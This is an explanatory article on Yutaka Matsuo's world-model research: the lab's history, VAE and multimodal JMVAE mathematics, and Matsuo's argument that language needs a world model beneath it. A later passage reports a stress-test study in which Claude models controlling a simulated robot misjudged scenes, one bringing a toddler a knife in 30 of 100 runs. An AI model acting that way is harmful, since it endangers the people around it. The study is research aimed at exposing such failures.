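# Yutaka Matsuo's research on world models and deep generative models

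## World models, generative models and the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab

Yutaka Matsuo is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo and a specialist in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. His laboratory, now called the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab, does much of its work on world models. A world model is a model that a machine learns from its observations and uses to predict future or unseen ones, usually taking its own actions into account. The lab builds many of its world models as deep generative models, which are neural networks that represent a probability distribution over data. This lets them generate an image or a sound and often infer the hidden causes behind it.

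Matsuo's other field is web mining, the extraction of information from web pages. According to Matsuo Lab's *Introduction to Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab* (2024), he received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2002, worked at a national research institute, and held a visiting post at Stanford from 2005. He became an associate professor at Tokyo in 2007 and a full professor in 2019. He also founded the Japan Deep Learning Association in 2017 and joined the board of SoftBank Group in 2019. More recently, Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab announced his appointment to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body.

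The lab's stated mission is "creating intelligence". According to the lab's *Fundamental Research*, its members hope to learn how human intelligence works by building it. In July 2024 about 20 researchers worked there in six units, one of them for world models. Yusuke Iwasawa, the associate professor the lab is now also named after, leads the fundamental research. The lab's slides list three themes for the world-model unit: combining several kinds of data, learning compact descriptions across space and time, and adapting to environments that are new to the model. Masahiro Suzuki took his doctorate at Tokyo in 2018 and wrote Pixyz, a software library for generative models. In a November 2022 interview, when he was a project assistant professor, he explained what the lab means by a world model.

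### The lab's definition

In that interview, Matsuo Lab's *What is the "World Model"?*, Suzuki defined a world model as a model that "acquires the structure of the external world through learning" from observations. He said it has two functions, prediction and inference. One of his examples was a glass that breaks when somebody knocks it to the ground. The glass could be on a table, with a robot's hand beside it and a camera above.

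Prediction supplies observations that the camera has not made, such as the next second of images as the glass slides towards the edge, or the side of the table that the camera cannot see. If the model is also given actions, it can predict things that have never happened, such as what the camera would show if the hand pushed twice as hard. Inference works in the opposite direction, from the images to a latent variable, written z, which is an unobserved quantity that summarises an observation compactly. For the glass, a useful z would hold its position and speed and little about the grain of the wood. Suzuki compared this to shogi, Japanese chess, whose players think about pieces and squares and ignore the exact angle at which a piece lies on the board. Good inference helps prediction because it is easier to predict how a few numbers will change than how a million pixels will.

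Engineers have long had another way to predict the fall: writing a simulator by hand. They enter the laws of motion, the friction of the table and the shape of the glass, and the program computes the rest. If the equations and measurements are right, the simulator is reliable even in places where no robot has been. But someone must supply the measurements, because the equations of motion do not turn a camera image into a position and a speed. A world model learns from data both how to interpret the image and how to predict the motion, so it is only as good as that data.

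A video predictor that takes no actions as input is closer to a world model. Given a clip of a hand moving towards a glass, it can generate a plausible and perhaps very sharp continuation. But it cannot compare a gentle push with a hard one, because the push is not an input. Suzuki said that people generally use the term "world model" when the model is linked to actions, though his definition does not strictly require it. He also counted the camera's viewpoint as the same kind of input as an action, which is why the lab's slides include a 2018 DeepMind system that reconstructs a scene from a few views.

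Model-free reinforcement learning chooses actions without predicting what the camera will show. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, and in the model-free form the machine directly learns which actions lead to rewards in each situation. A robot that breaks enough glasses learns to push them gently. If its owner then wants the glass to land in a bin below the table, most of that experience is of little use, whereas a model of how glasses slide and fall would help with both goals.

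The term "world model" has a looser meaning outside the lab. In June 2026, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and her company World Labs divided world models by their output, according to *世界模型* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报: a "renderer" produces pixels, a "simulator" produces geometry and physical states, and a "planner" produces actions. Suzuki instead defines world models by what they have learned and what they can predict, regardless of the form of their output.

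Suzuki also explained why the lab studies world models. He said Matsuo used to call the world model the "intelligence of a child", the intuitive grasp of things that comes before mathematics or tidying a room. In Suzuki's account, classical AI failed because it started with adult reasoning and had no knowledge of the world. Matsuo later developed this idea into a "two-story architecture", with language on top of perception and action. The mathematics below doesn't depend on this claim about what intelligence requires, or support it.

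### The variational autoencoder

The basic tool for learning a latent variable in this tradition is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. For example, x could be a single photograph of the glass, with 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. The latent variable z could be ten numbers whose meanings nobody specifies in advance.

The model starts from a prior, p(z), a fixed distribution that describes z before any photograph arrives. The usual choice is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve around zero for each of the ten numbers. A neural network called the decoder, p(x|z), turns any given z into a distribution over photographs. Together they define how probable a photograph is, as lecture slides from Nagoya University set out:

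```
p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz
```

Training should make p(x) high for real photographs. The trouble is the integral, which runs over every possible z, and almost all of them decode to something other than this glass on this table. Drawing values of z blindly from the prior would hardly ever hit one that matters. So the VAE has another network, the encoder, q(z|x), which looks at the photograph and proposes where the right z probably lies, as a mean and a spread for each of the ten numbers. The two networks then train together on one quantity, the evidence lower bound:

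```
ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z))
```

The term E_q[log p(x|z)] measures reconstruction. It is the average log probability that the decoder assigns to the original photograph, x, when z is drawn from the encoder's distribution, q. If z omits the position of the glass, the decoder puts the glass in the wrong place and the term falls. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here it penalizes the encoder for departing from the prior.

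For one latent number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the KL penalty is ½(1² + 0.5² − log 0.5² − 1), or about 0.82. Keeping a detail in that number improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 0.82. The position of the glass will usually raise it enough, but the grain of the wood may not. If no detail does, the encoder returns the prior for every photograph and z carries no information.

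The name "lower bound" comes from an identity:

```
log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))
```

The last term is the divergence between the encoder's proposed distribution and the true distribution of z given the photograph, which nobody can compute directly. Since a divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). For a fixed decoder, log p(x) does not depend on the encoder, so changing the encoder to raise the ELBO reduces the divergence by the same amount. According to slides by NTT Communications (2024), a VAE adjusts the decoder at the same time, so raising the ELBO improves both the inference and the model of the data.

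### Adding time and actions

One photograph cannot show whether the glass is moving. A world model therefore needs a z for each moment, z_t, and a rule for getting from one moment to the next given the action a:

```
p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
```

This transition takes the place of the fixed prior. The encoder now proposes z_t from the new image together with the previous latent and action, and the ELBO becomes a sum over time steps:

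```
Σ_t  E_q[ log p(x_t | z_t)
        − KL( q(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, x_t) || p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) ) ]
```

The reconstruction term is unchanged, but the divergence now compares what the encoder infers from the image with what the transition predicted before the image was available. If the model predicts that the glass will stay put when the hand has just shoved it, the penalty at the next frame is large. Training reduces this penalty by improving the prediction.

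With a further small network that predicts the reward of a latent state (high for a glass near the target spot, very low for one on the floor), an agent can plan without touching anything:

```
infer the current z from the images so far
for each candidate sequence of pushes:
    roll z forward with the transition, push by push
    add up the predicted rewards
carry out the first push of the best sequence, look again, repeat
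```

Testing 500 candidate sequences of ten pushes takes 5,000 simulated pushes, none of which can break a real glass. The search needs only latents and rewards, so the decoder doesn't have to run. Suzuki mentioned another advantage of a model made of neural networks, which is that it is differentiable. One can therefore calculate in which direction to change a push to improve the outcome, instead of only trying pushes at random.

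All of this depends on the model making accurate predictions for the situations and actions the planner considers. If no glass in the training data ever went over the edge, the model may well predict that one would hover, and a search for high reward will produce plans that exploit that error. Suzuki named learning a good model from a limited range of observations as a major challenge for the field.

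The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the brain carries a small-scale model of reality, as 科技日报 recounts, and control engineers have long spoken of internal models. The modern form of the idea dates from *World Models* (2018) by David Ha, then at Google Brain, and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In their system, a VAE compressed each frame of a video game into a latent, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) predicted the next latent from the current one and the action, and a small controller chose what to do. They tried it on a car-racing game and a game of dodging projectiles. In the second, the controller practised inside a "dream" generated by the model and then played the real game. Ha, now chief executive of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, credited the split between controller and world model to Schmidhuber's papers, which go back to 1990, in a talk that Sakana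 AI (2026) published. *World Models* added a demonstration that the scheme works from raw pixels with deep networks.

### The endowed chair and the courses

In July 2021 the University of Tokyo set up a World Model and Simulator endowed chair, a teaching and research post that companies pay for. Square Enix AI & Arts Alchemy, a subsidiary of the video game company, gave the founding donation, and Sony Group and NEC joined that October. In a joint press release (Square Enix, 2021), the partners described a shift in AI from data collected in the real world to data generated in simulation. They saw world models as the next step, in which deep learning builds the simulated space itself. They also planned research on how an AI might understand words through such a model, which is Matsuo's theme.

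The University of Tokyo's list of endowed chairs (2026) puts the chair's funding at 550 million yen for a term from July 2021 to June 2026, more than for any other yen-funded chair then running in the Graduate School of Engineering. A chair in large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, had 4 million dollars from Google. The university's page about the chair, *Endowed Chair*, lists Matsuo with two other professors, Hajime Asama and Jun Ota.

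The chair's first course was online and open only to the university's own students, who presented their final projects in May 2022. Later that year Matsuo Lab's *Enrollment for “World Models and Intelligence” now open* (2022) invited students from elsewhere, provided that they had mastered the basics of deep learning. Further editions followed in 2023 and 2024, as Matsuo Lab and Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab announced. A participant's or reader's notes on the web, under the title *世界モデル* ("World model"), preserve a syllabus of eight sessions, here in translation:

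1. Overview of world models
2. Deep generative models
3. Using simulators, and reinforcement learning
4. Control models and model-based reinforcement learning
5. Modelling space and time with deep generative models
6. Self-supervised learning and Transformers
7. World models and scene understanding
8. Towards intelligence through world models

Self-supervised learning trains models on data without human labels, and the Transformer is the network design behind most language models. Special sessions covered building simulators, AI on small devices, and image recognition and robotics. The lab's view of the subject therefore includes control as much as image generation, and it also includes hand-written simulators as training environments. Language does not appear in any session title, which is a little surprising given the chair's plans.

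The lab also has a separate course on deep generative models. Another set of notes, *生成モデル* ("Generative models"), is probably a record of this course, since it outlines seven sessions under the same title. The sessions run from VAEs through generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to fool another, to diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data step by step. The last session is on world models.

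Suzuki said in 2022 that the lab had launched "(probably)" the world's first lecture course to teach world models systematically, though he cited no survey of other universities. Courses on the subject have since become common. The Technical University of Munich offers a *Master-Seminar on World Models*, and a Korean course by Bae covers much the same mix of topics as the Tokyo course, with four weeks on reinforcement learning, three on recurrent networks and Transformers, three on generative models and four on world models.

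Most of the lab's courses are free and online, and junior high school pupils can take part, according to Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Lecture Overview*; young researchers and former participants write the materials and teach. Attendance across all courses rose from 139 in fiscal 2014 to 5,659 in 2022 and 12,480 in 2023, according to Matsuo Lab. These totals don't list world models separately, and 4,923 of the 2023 attendances were for an introductory data science course.

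Matsuo Lab's course menu lists world models, deep reinforcement learning and deep generative models among its applied deep learning courses. These three are undated, though a beginners' data science course on the same menu is labelled "2026 Winter". The menu also includes courses on large language models and intelligent robotics, and an introduction to "Physical AI", the current name for AI that acts through machines. Beginners start with Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Deep Learning Basic 2026*, a course in its twelfth year that goes from simple neural networks to deep generative models.

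## Matsuo's argument that language needs a world model beneath it

On 9 June 2020, a year before the endowed chair began, Matsuo spoke about world models and symbols at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *次世代ＡＩ研究開発* (2020) ("Next-generation AI research and development") reproduces the talk and the discussion after it. That December, he repeated the core of the argument at a government economics institute, in his slides *相対化する知性* (2020), roughly "Relativising intelligence".

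AI researchers have long argued over whether intelligence rests on symbols or on patterns. Matsuo's two-story architecture has a level for each. The lower story, which he calls the animal OS, handles perception and movement, as in any animal. The upper story, the language app, handles listening to other people and answering them. His example of a language app in 2020 was BERT, a Transformer that Google had trained on text, along with the many models related to it.

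### From prediction to language

The argument starts from the definition of intelligence given by Jeff Hawkins, who wrote *On Intelligence*, as the power to predict the future from memories. Matsuo restates this in terms a robot builder could use, saying that the brain predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the commands going out to the muscles or motors.

To do that, the brain needs a simulator it can run ahead of events. Nobody programs this simulator, or world model, so the brain must have learned it. Language works by using it. If someone says "the glass is about to fall", a listener who understands can run the scene forward and know roughly where the pieces will land, although the sentence didn't mention any pieces. In the December slides, Matsuo contrasted animals, which use the loop of perception and movement to make longer plans, with humans, who can also start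 the loop from words and imagine things that aren't there.

The animal OS predicts what it will perceive, and the language app predicts what other people will say. They share latent variables, but the world model comes first and the language app connects to it. Suzuki describes the same order within a single lifetime, where a child's intelligence must come before an adult's.

This is why Matsuo objected to feeding images and sentences together into one Transformer, as several groups had done by 2020 in systems such as ViLBERT and VisualBERT. He acknowledged that the approach had raised accuracy on nearly every task they tried, but said that putting both kinds of data in was not the point. He wanted perception of the real world and control of a robot to be central and to have their own objective.

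Matsuo didn't want to add a logic engine to a neural network either. He sided with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, who wanted to extend deep learning until it could handle symbols itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw deep learning as one technique among several, to be combined with symbols.

### How language might have arisen

Matsuo also hypothesized about why humans have an upper story. Human brains differ little from those of other apes, so he looked for small changes that could explain it. He proposed an extra term in the brain's reward and a switch from continuous to discrete signals.

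A baby monkey can cling to its mother's fur, but a human mother has to put her baby down and needs to know when it is safe to walk away. The baby has to cry loudly enough to summon her, and after a month or so she can tell whether it is hungry or has a wet nappy. Matsuo cited the language researcher Kazuo Okanoya, who argues that a species can learn speech only if it can hold its breath at will, and Matsuo connected that ability to crying.

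The rest of the hypothesis is based on distillation, a machine learning technique that Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2015. A small neural network learns from the outputs of a large one and can end up more accurate than if it had learned alone. Matsuo thinks a similar process, which he calls "social distillation", happens between people. Someone who has mastered a skill puts it into words, which serve as labels for the next learner. That learner needs less brain capacity to reach the same level and can use the rest to go further. Over generations, this packs more and more knowledge into a brain of fixed size.

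Dividing speech into discrete sounds would have made it possible. A mother can tell how her baby feels from pitch and tone alone, but to teach one another, men, women and children need sounds that count as the same word whatever the shape of the speaker's throat. Matsuo suggests that at some point the brain began to reward correct guesses about these discrete sounds, which would also explain why people like stories and music.

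Matsuo himself noted Hinton's finding that a student network learns better from the teacher's continuous outputs than from discrete labels. In this respect words are a poor channel for distillation, though they may still be the best one available between two brains. Researchers could test the part of the hypothesis about distillation with neural networks, but it is hard to see how they could test the part about fur.

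Matsuo mapped the two stories onto the brain, with the world model in Wernicke's area and the language system in Broca's, though he called this largely speculation. Damage to Wernicke's area can leave speech fluent but senseless, while damage to Broca's area reduces speech to strings of content words but leaves comprehension fairly good. An obvious problem with the mapping is that many people with Wernicke's aphasia can still pour a drink or catch a falling cup, which would be strange if the damage had destroyed their model of the physical world.

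### A loss with four terms

The talk ended with a research programme, which Matsuo summed up as a world model plus BERT, distillation, several agents, an automatic search for good network designs, and closeness to real data. A teacher network would learn how best to pass on what it knew, and a student network would look for the design that learned best from it. Together they would minimise something like this:

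```
L = perception prediction error
  + utterance prediction error
  + performance loss of other agents
  + distance to real data
```

Suppose a hand shoves the glass and it slides 10 cm, and the model predicts the glass's position as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm (the numbers are invented). If the model predicts no movement, the perception error, leaving out a constant, is ½(10/2)², or 12.5. If it predicts a 9 cm slide, the error is ½(1/2)², or about 0.13. This term therefore rewards accurate predictions about shoves and friction, even when nobody in the room is talking.

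Now a bystander says, "Watch out, the glass is going to", and the next word is "fall". A language app that has access only to text has to divide probability among "fall", "spill", "crack" and other words. If it gives "fall" a probability of 0.2, the utterance error is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. A language app that can read the glass's position and speed from the shared latent variables might give "fall" 0.8, for an error of about 0.2. Minimizing the utterance term therefore favors using the world model in this case. But if the bystander says "I knocked the glass off the table and it", "broke" is a good guess from text alone, so using the world model barely reduces the error.

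The third term falls when an agent's words help others, for instance when a warning lets a second robot catch the glass. The fourth is there because agents left to themselves would invent a code no human could follow. Matsuo disparagingly called experiments that stop at such a code "yakkō research", from the Japanese for "we tried it and this is what happened". He wanted to use real robots, 3D simulations, YouTube videos and text to bring the agents closer to human life. He gave no weights for the terms and reported no experiment with the full loss, so the loss is a rough proposal for possible future research.

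### How well the premises hold

Hawkins's definition of intelligence as prediction is the easiest to attack, and Matsuo supplied the counterexample. A few months before the talk, DeepMind had announced a model-free system that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set without learning to predict the games. Matsuo replied that an Atari player has only a few possible moves and can make an enormous number of attempts, which a real robot can't. The need to learn from fewer attempts is a good reason to want a world model, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists of prediction.

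The claim that prediction requires a learned simulator is better supported, at least for robots that must plan in places nobody has measured. The argument depends most on the claim that understanding language means using that simulator, which had the least support. Matsuo offered the aphasia cases and his evolutionary account, but no experiment in which a machine with such a simulator understood sentences that a machine without one did not. Even if perception comes before language in both evolution and childhood, engineers don't have to build machines in that order.

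One of Matsuo's own answers is in tension with this argument. A listener asked whether the language app might really be trying to predict the mother's feelings behind her words. Matsuo agreed, and said that a system trying to predict more accurately comes to predict the hidden variables behind the data. If so, a network trained only on utterances may learn to infer the objects and events behind them, including the glasses, tables and falls that much of what people say depends on.

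Small experiments suggest that training on sequences can produce an internal world model, though an imperfect one. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a Transformer only on move sequences from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they edited that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for New York taxi rides. It nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was full of impossible streets, and the network failed when it had to handle detours. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a network's internal model is sound.

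### Nakashima's and Taniguchi's replies

Hideyuki Nakashima, then president of Sapporo City University, moderated the 2020 session and thought Matsuo's account was missing something. He distinguished prediction, which goes from one physical state to the next, from anticipation, which involves moving up to a level of symbols and stories, reasoning there, and coming back down. He argued that stories have their own laws and that bottom-up learning won't capture all of them.

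In the session, Nakashima wanted a hybrid, with learning from below and inference from above. He was not defending the old symbolic AI. Nakashima (2019), in *複雑系情報処理としてのAI研究とその方法論* ("AI research as the information processing of complex systems, and its methodology"), had described how early AI tried to turn the whole outside world into symbols and then couldn't pick out the relevant ones. But he also wrote that learning depends on past data and is not all-powerful.

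His example was the checker shadow illusion, in which two squares of a chessboard are the same shade of grey but the one in shadow looks lighter. He said that a viewer has to know the dark patch is a shadow to see it that way, and that a machine would need a layer of symbols to do the same. I don't think the example shows that symbols are necessary. A network trained to recognise surfaces under changing light would probably learn to discount shadows, with or without a symbol for "shadow".

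Matsuo answered that nobody needs to add symbols on top. He said there are two reward systems, and the one for utterances produced the symbols. Nakashima objected that this only pushed the problem back onto the reward system. Matsuo replied that predictions about utterances can build on one another, and that mathematics and logic are an unusual late product of this. Asked whether the upper story would need a special mechanism for chaining "A implies B" with "B implies C", he said no. Later results support him on that point. His slides *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* ("Recent trends in AI and the development of its ecosystem"; Matsuo, 2025) report that OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 374 and 369 out of 550 on the University of Tokyo's hardest entrance exam, where the pass mark was 368.7. Language models have since advanced much further in mathematics. But the same result weakens the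 claim that a machine needs a child's intelligence before it can have an adult's.

Tadahiro Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University, the session's other speaker, agreed with Matsuo about learning from the bottom up but argued that symbols and their meanings emerge socially. In his view, the way people group things into concepts is partly arbitrary, as are the labels they use, and a community keeps both consistent so that its members can communicate. Meanings therefore shift between a home and an office, or from one year to the next, and a machine has to keep up with them. He thought the classic question of how to "ground" a fixed set of symbols in the world was the wrong question.

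In one experiment Taniguchi presented, a robot drove along corridors, building a map, while a person occasionally said things like "we've come to the printer room". The robot started with no vocabulary, picked out the recurring word, linked it to a place, and could then go there on request. In another experiment, with Suzuki among the researchers, separate modules grouped images of digits and recordings of the spoken digits. When the modules were simply connected, they reached accuracies of 62% and 27%; when they learned together, accuracy exceeded 90%. This is modest evidence that sharing variables between words and perceptions improves the learning of both. It doesn't show that perception has to come first, and Taniguchi said that his robots were still far from general language learning.

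### The evidence from language models

In December 2020 Matsuo wrote that OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 did not grasp meaning, and that the AI of the day was incapable of "true understanding of meaning" (in translation). Given the sentence "There is a big apple tree", such a model has learned that "apple" often appears near "fruit", but not what an apple is. He granted that language models could match human accuracy anyway, and expected a system with the right mechanism to go well beyond it. High scores on language tests therefore can't refute his argument. Controlling a body is a fairer test, because the lack of a world model ought to affect performance there.

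Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test, in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised five times per task, kept only its own notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, so it couldn't pass just by replaying its practice runs. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts a less formal trial from September 2026. An OpenAI employee gave the company's GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five rounds it painted a very good Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a model only knows which words go together.

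GPT-6 Astra can also build a world model while working on an unfamiliar task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, invented a shorthand to track the state, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Here the language layer produced the world model, which reverses Matsuo's order. However, the games are abstract and don't involve physical properties such as weight and friction.

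In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models would fail in ordinary use, but the results still show the large gap Matsuo described between knowing something in words and recognising it in a room.

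In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, and the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks when steering an arm directly. They did much better when they gave high-level commands to a pretrained controller. That setup looks a lot like a language app on top of an animal OS, although the language model and controller exchange commands and camera images rather than sharing latent variables. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra.

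Matsuo's best available reply comes from his own theory of social distillation. People with world models wrote the text, so a language model learns from billions of teachers and unsurprisingly picks up much of what they knew. Today's leading models also learn from images, which gives them part of the layer beneath language. They should lack whatever people never manage to put into words. Matsuo said in the December slides that a craftsman can learn a skill with very many parameters but can't pass it on in language.

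An October 2026 test of four leading models fits this version's prediction fairly well. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the general models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised controller at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles. However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two studies in which Astra beat the best specialised models at manipulation.

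This reply also requires conceding that a machine can acquire much of a world model through language, so the lower story no longer has to come first. The remaining claim is about physical skill and the resources needed to learn it, and current advocates of world models tend to focus on that claim. Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese company Shengshu, told 科技日报 that language models lack a real grasp of weight, softness and collisions. Yann LeCun, who is building world models to a different design, told a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

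### Matsuo's later statements

It is unclear whether Matsuo would still defend the argument as he put it in 2020. He and LeCun wrote *Deep learning, reinforcement learning, and world models*, a 2022 review of talks at a symposium on AI and brain science, with six others. Its abstract calls deep learning and reinforcement learning seemingly indispensable for human-level AI, and doesn't mention two stories.

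In April 2025 Matsuo presented slides on AI trends to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He listed world models as one of his lab's research themes, alongside large language models, robotics and brain-inspired intelligence. He forecast growth in AI agents for desk work and in robots for physical work, and said the robots would need large amounts of data and foundation models for perception and movement. The two-story architecture does not appear in the slides, but this is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since much of the presentation was about start-ups and regional business.

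The Nikkei newspaper interviewed him that August, but Matsuo Lab's *Nikkei Newspaper published an interview with Prof. Matsuo* (2025) only links to the article and does not describe his views. No restatement of the argument from 2026 has been found, nor has any retraction.

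## Generative models of several kinds of data, and the Pixyz library

Matsuo's two-story architecture requires perception and language to share latent variables. Four years before he presented it, his lab had published a method for learning such variables from pairs of images and labels. Suppose a photograph of the glass, x, comes with a description, w, such as "a glass near the edge of a table". The photograph and the description are two modalities, or kinds of data about the same thing. The method aims to learn one latent variable, z, that underlies both and can be inferred from either one or from both together. A machine could then use z to generate a description from a photograph, or a picture from a description.

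Older methods could do only part of this. Deep Boltzmann machines, an earlier type of generative network, could translate in both directions, but their training relied on slow repeated sampling, which made them impractical for natural images. Conditional VAEs could handle images but worked in only one direction, so a model that produced images from words could not do the reverse.

### The joint multimodal VAE

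Suzuki, Nakayama and Matsuo (2016), in *Joint Multimodal Learning with Deep Generative Models*, extended the VAE to both modalities at once. Their joint multimodal VAE (JMVAE) represents how probable a photograph and a description are as a pair:

```
p(x,w) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) p(w|z) dz
```

Each modality has its own decoder, because pixels and words need different networks and distributions. Multiplying the decoders assumes that the photograph and the description are independent given z, so z must carry everything they have in common. If z left out the position of the glass, the model would pair pictures of a glass in the middle of the table with captions about a glass at the edge.

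A joint encoder, q(z|x,w), takes both modalities as input, and the ELBO has a reconstruction term for each:

```
L_JM = E_q[log p(x|z) + log p(w|z)] − KL(q(z|x,w) || p(z))
```

The joint encoder is a fixed network that takes both inputs, but in translation one is normally missing because it is what the model has to generate. The simplest way to fill the gap is with zeros, a version that Suzuki and colleagues called JMVAE-zero. If the photograph is missing, however, the zeros amount to one particular image that never accompanied the caption in training, so the resulting z can be meaningless.

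Their remedy, JMVAE-kl, adds an encoder for each modality alone and pulls both towards the joint encoder:

```
L = L_JM − α [ KL(q(z|x,w) || q(z|x)) + KL(q(z|x,w) || q(z|w)) ]
```

The weight α sets the strength of the pull. Suppose three photographs share the caption "a glass near the edge of a table", and the joint encoder places them at z = 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.1. The average penalty is smallest when q(z|w) is a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a variance of about 0.77, which is wide enough to cover all three. The word encoder thus learns how much the caption leaves unspecified. *A survey of multimodal deep generative models* (Suzuki and Matsuo, 2022) reports that Vedantam and colleagues later proved a general version of this result, in which the penalty pulls each single-modality encoder towards the average of the joint encodings that go with its input.

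Suzuki and colleagues tested the model on two datasets, MNIST and CelebA. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and they treated the digit labels as the second modality. They trained on 50,000 MNIST examples and tested on 10,000. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as eyeglasses and mustache. They used 191,899 of these photographs.

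On MNIST, JMVAE modeled images no worse for learning their labels too. The average log-likelihood of a test image, where higher is better, was −86.55 for the best JMVAE and −86.91 for an ordinary VAE. Missing inputs had a much larger effect. For images given their labels, JMVAE-zero scored −84.64 when its encoder had both inputs and −4,838 when zeros replaced the image. The second score is far worse than the roughly −543 that a model would get by giving each pixel an equal chance of being black or white.

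The separate label encoder raised the score to −129.6 with α at 0.01 and to −112.7 with α at 1. Some gap was bound to remain, because a label doesn't determine how somebody wrote the digit. The stronger pull with α at 1 also lowered the log-likelihood of the images alone to −89.20, below that of the ordinary VAE. A conditional VAE, which only generates images from labels, slightly beat every JMVAE at that task, with −83.80.

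On CelebA they combined every model with a generative adversarial network to get sharper pictures. For faces, the JMVAE scored −4,141 and the VAE scored −4,439. For faces given their attributes, the JMVAE scored −4,130 and the conditional VAE scored −4,152. However, they calculated the score for faces given attributes with an encoder that also had the face as input, so it doesn't measure how well the attribute encoder works alone. The evidence for how well it works alone is a set of sample pictures.

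They also inferred attributes for the Mona Lisa and a portrait of Mozart, then edited the portraits by changing those attributes. The method generated two average faces, one with the old attributes and one with the new, and added the difference to the original pixels, so the edits are less impressive than they sound. Ten digit labels and 40 attributes are also much simpler than language. A follow-up, *Improving Bi-directional Generation between Different Modalities with Variational Autoencoders* (2018), kept the shared z and the separate decoders.

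### Products and mixtures of experts

JMVAE-kl needs a separate encoder for every combination of inputs it might receive, which means three encoders for two modalities, seven for three and 1,023 for ten. Later researchers instead trained one encoder, or "expert", for each modality and combined the experts' outputs with a formula. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that the main methods of this kind make the same assumption about how the data arise and differ only in how they infer z.

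An invented example with a single latent number, z, shows how they differ. The closer the glass is to the edge, the larger z is. Its prior is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The image expert infers N(2, 0.5) from the photograph, and the word expert infers a less precise N(1, 1) from the description.

Wu and Goodman's MVAE of 2018 multiplies the experts and the prior together. With bell curves, the product is another bell curve. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the separate precisions, and its mean is their precision-weighted average:

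```
precision = 1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1       = 4,  so the variance is 0.25
mean      = (1×0 + 2×2 + 1×1) / 4   = 1.25
```

The product is narrower than the prior or either expert, as it should be if the photograph and the description are independent evidence. When the description is missing, the model leaves out the description's factor, and the product has a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.33. With no inputs, the model returns the prior.

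The MMVAE (Shi et al., 2019) averages the experts' distributions instead. With equal weights, this means drawing z from the image expert half the time and from the word expert the other half. The mixture has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.0, of which 0.75 is the experts' average variance and 0.25 comes from the distance between their means. The estimate from both inputs is therefore no more precise than the one from the words alone.

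Now suppose the caption is wrong and describes a glass in the middle of the table, so that the word expert infers N(−2, 1):

| | Word expert N(1, 1) | Word expert N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Product with the prior | mean 1.25, variance 0.25 | mean 0.5, variance 0.25 |
| Equal mixture | mean 1.5, variance 1.0 | mean 0, variance 4.75 |

The product now centres on 0.5, a position that neither input supports. Its variance doesn't change, because the precision doesn't depend on the means, so a robot using this z would have no sign that the inputs conflict. The mixture has one hump near 2 and another near −2. Each draw fits only one input, but the mixture's large variance reveals the conflict.

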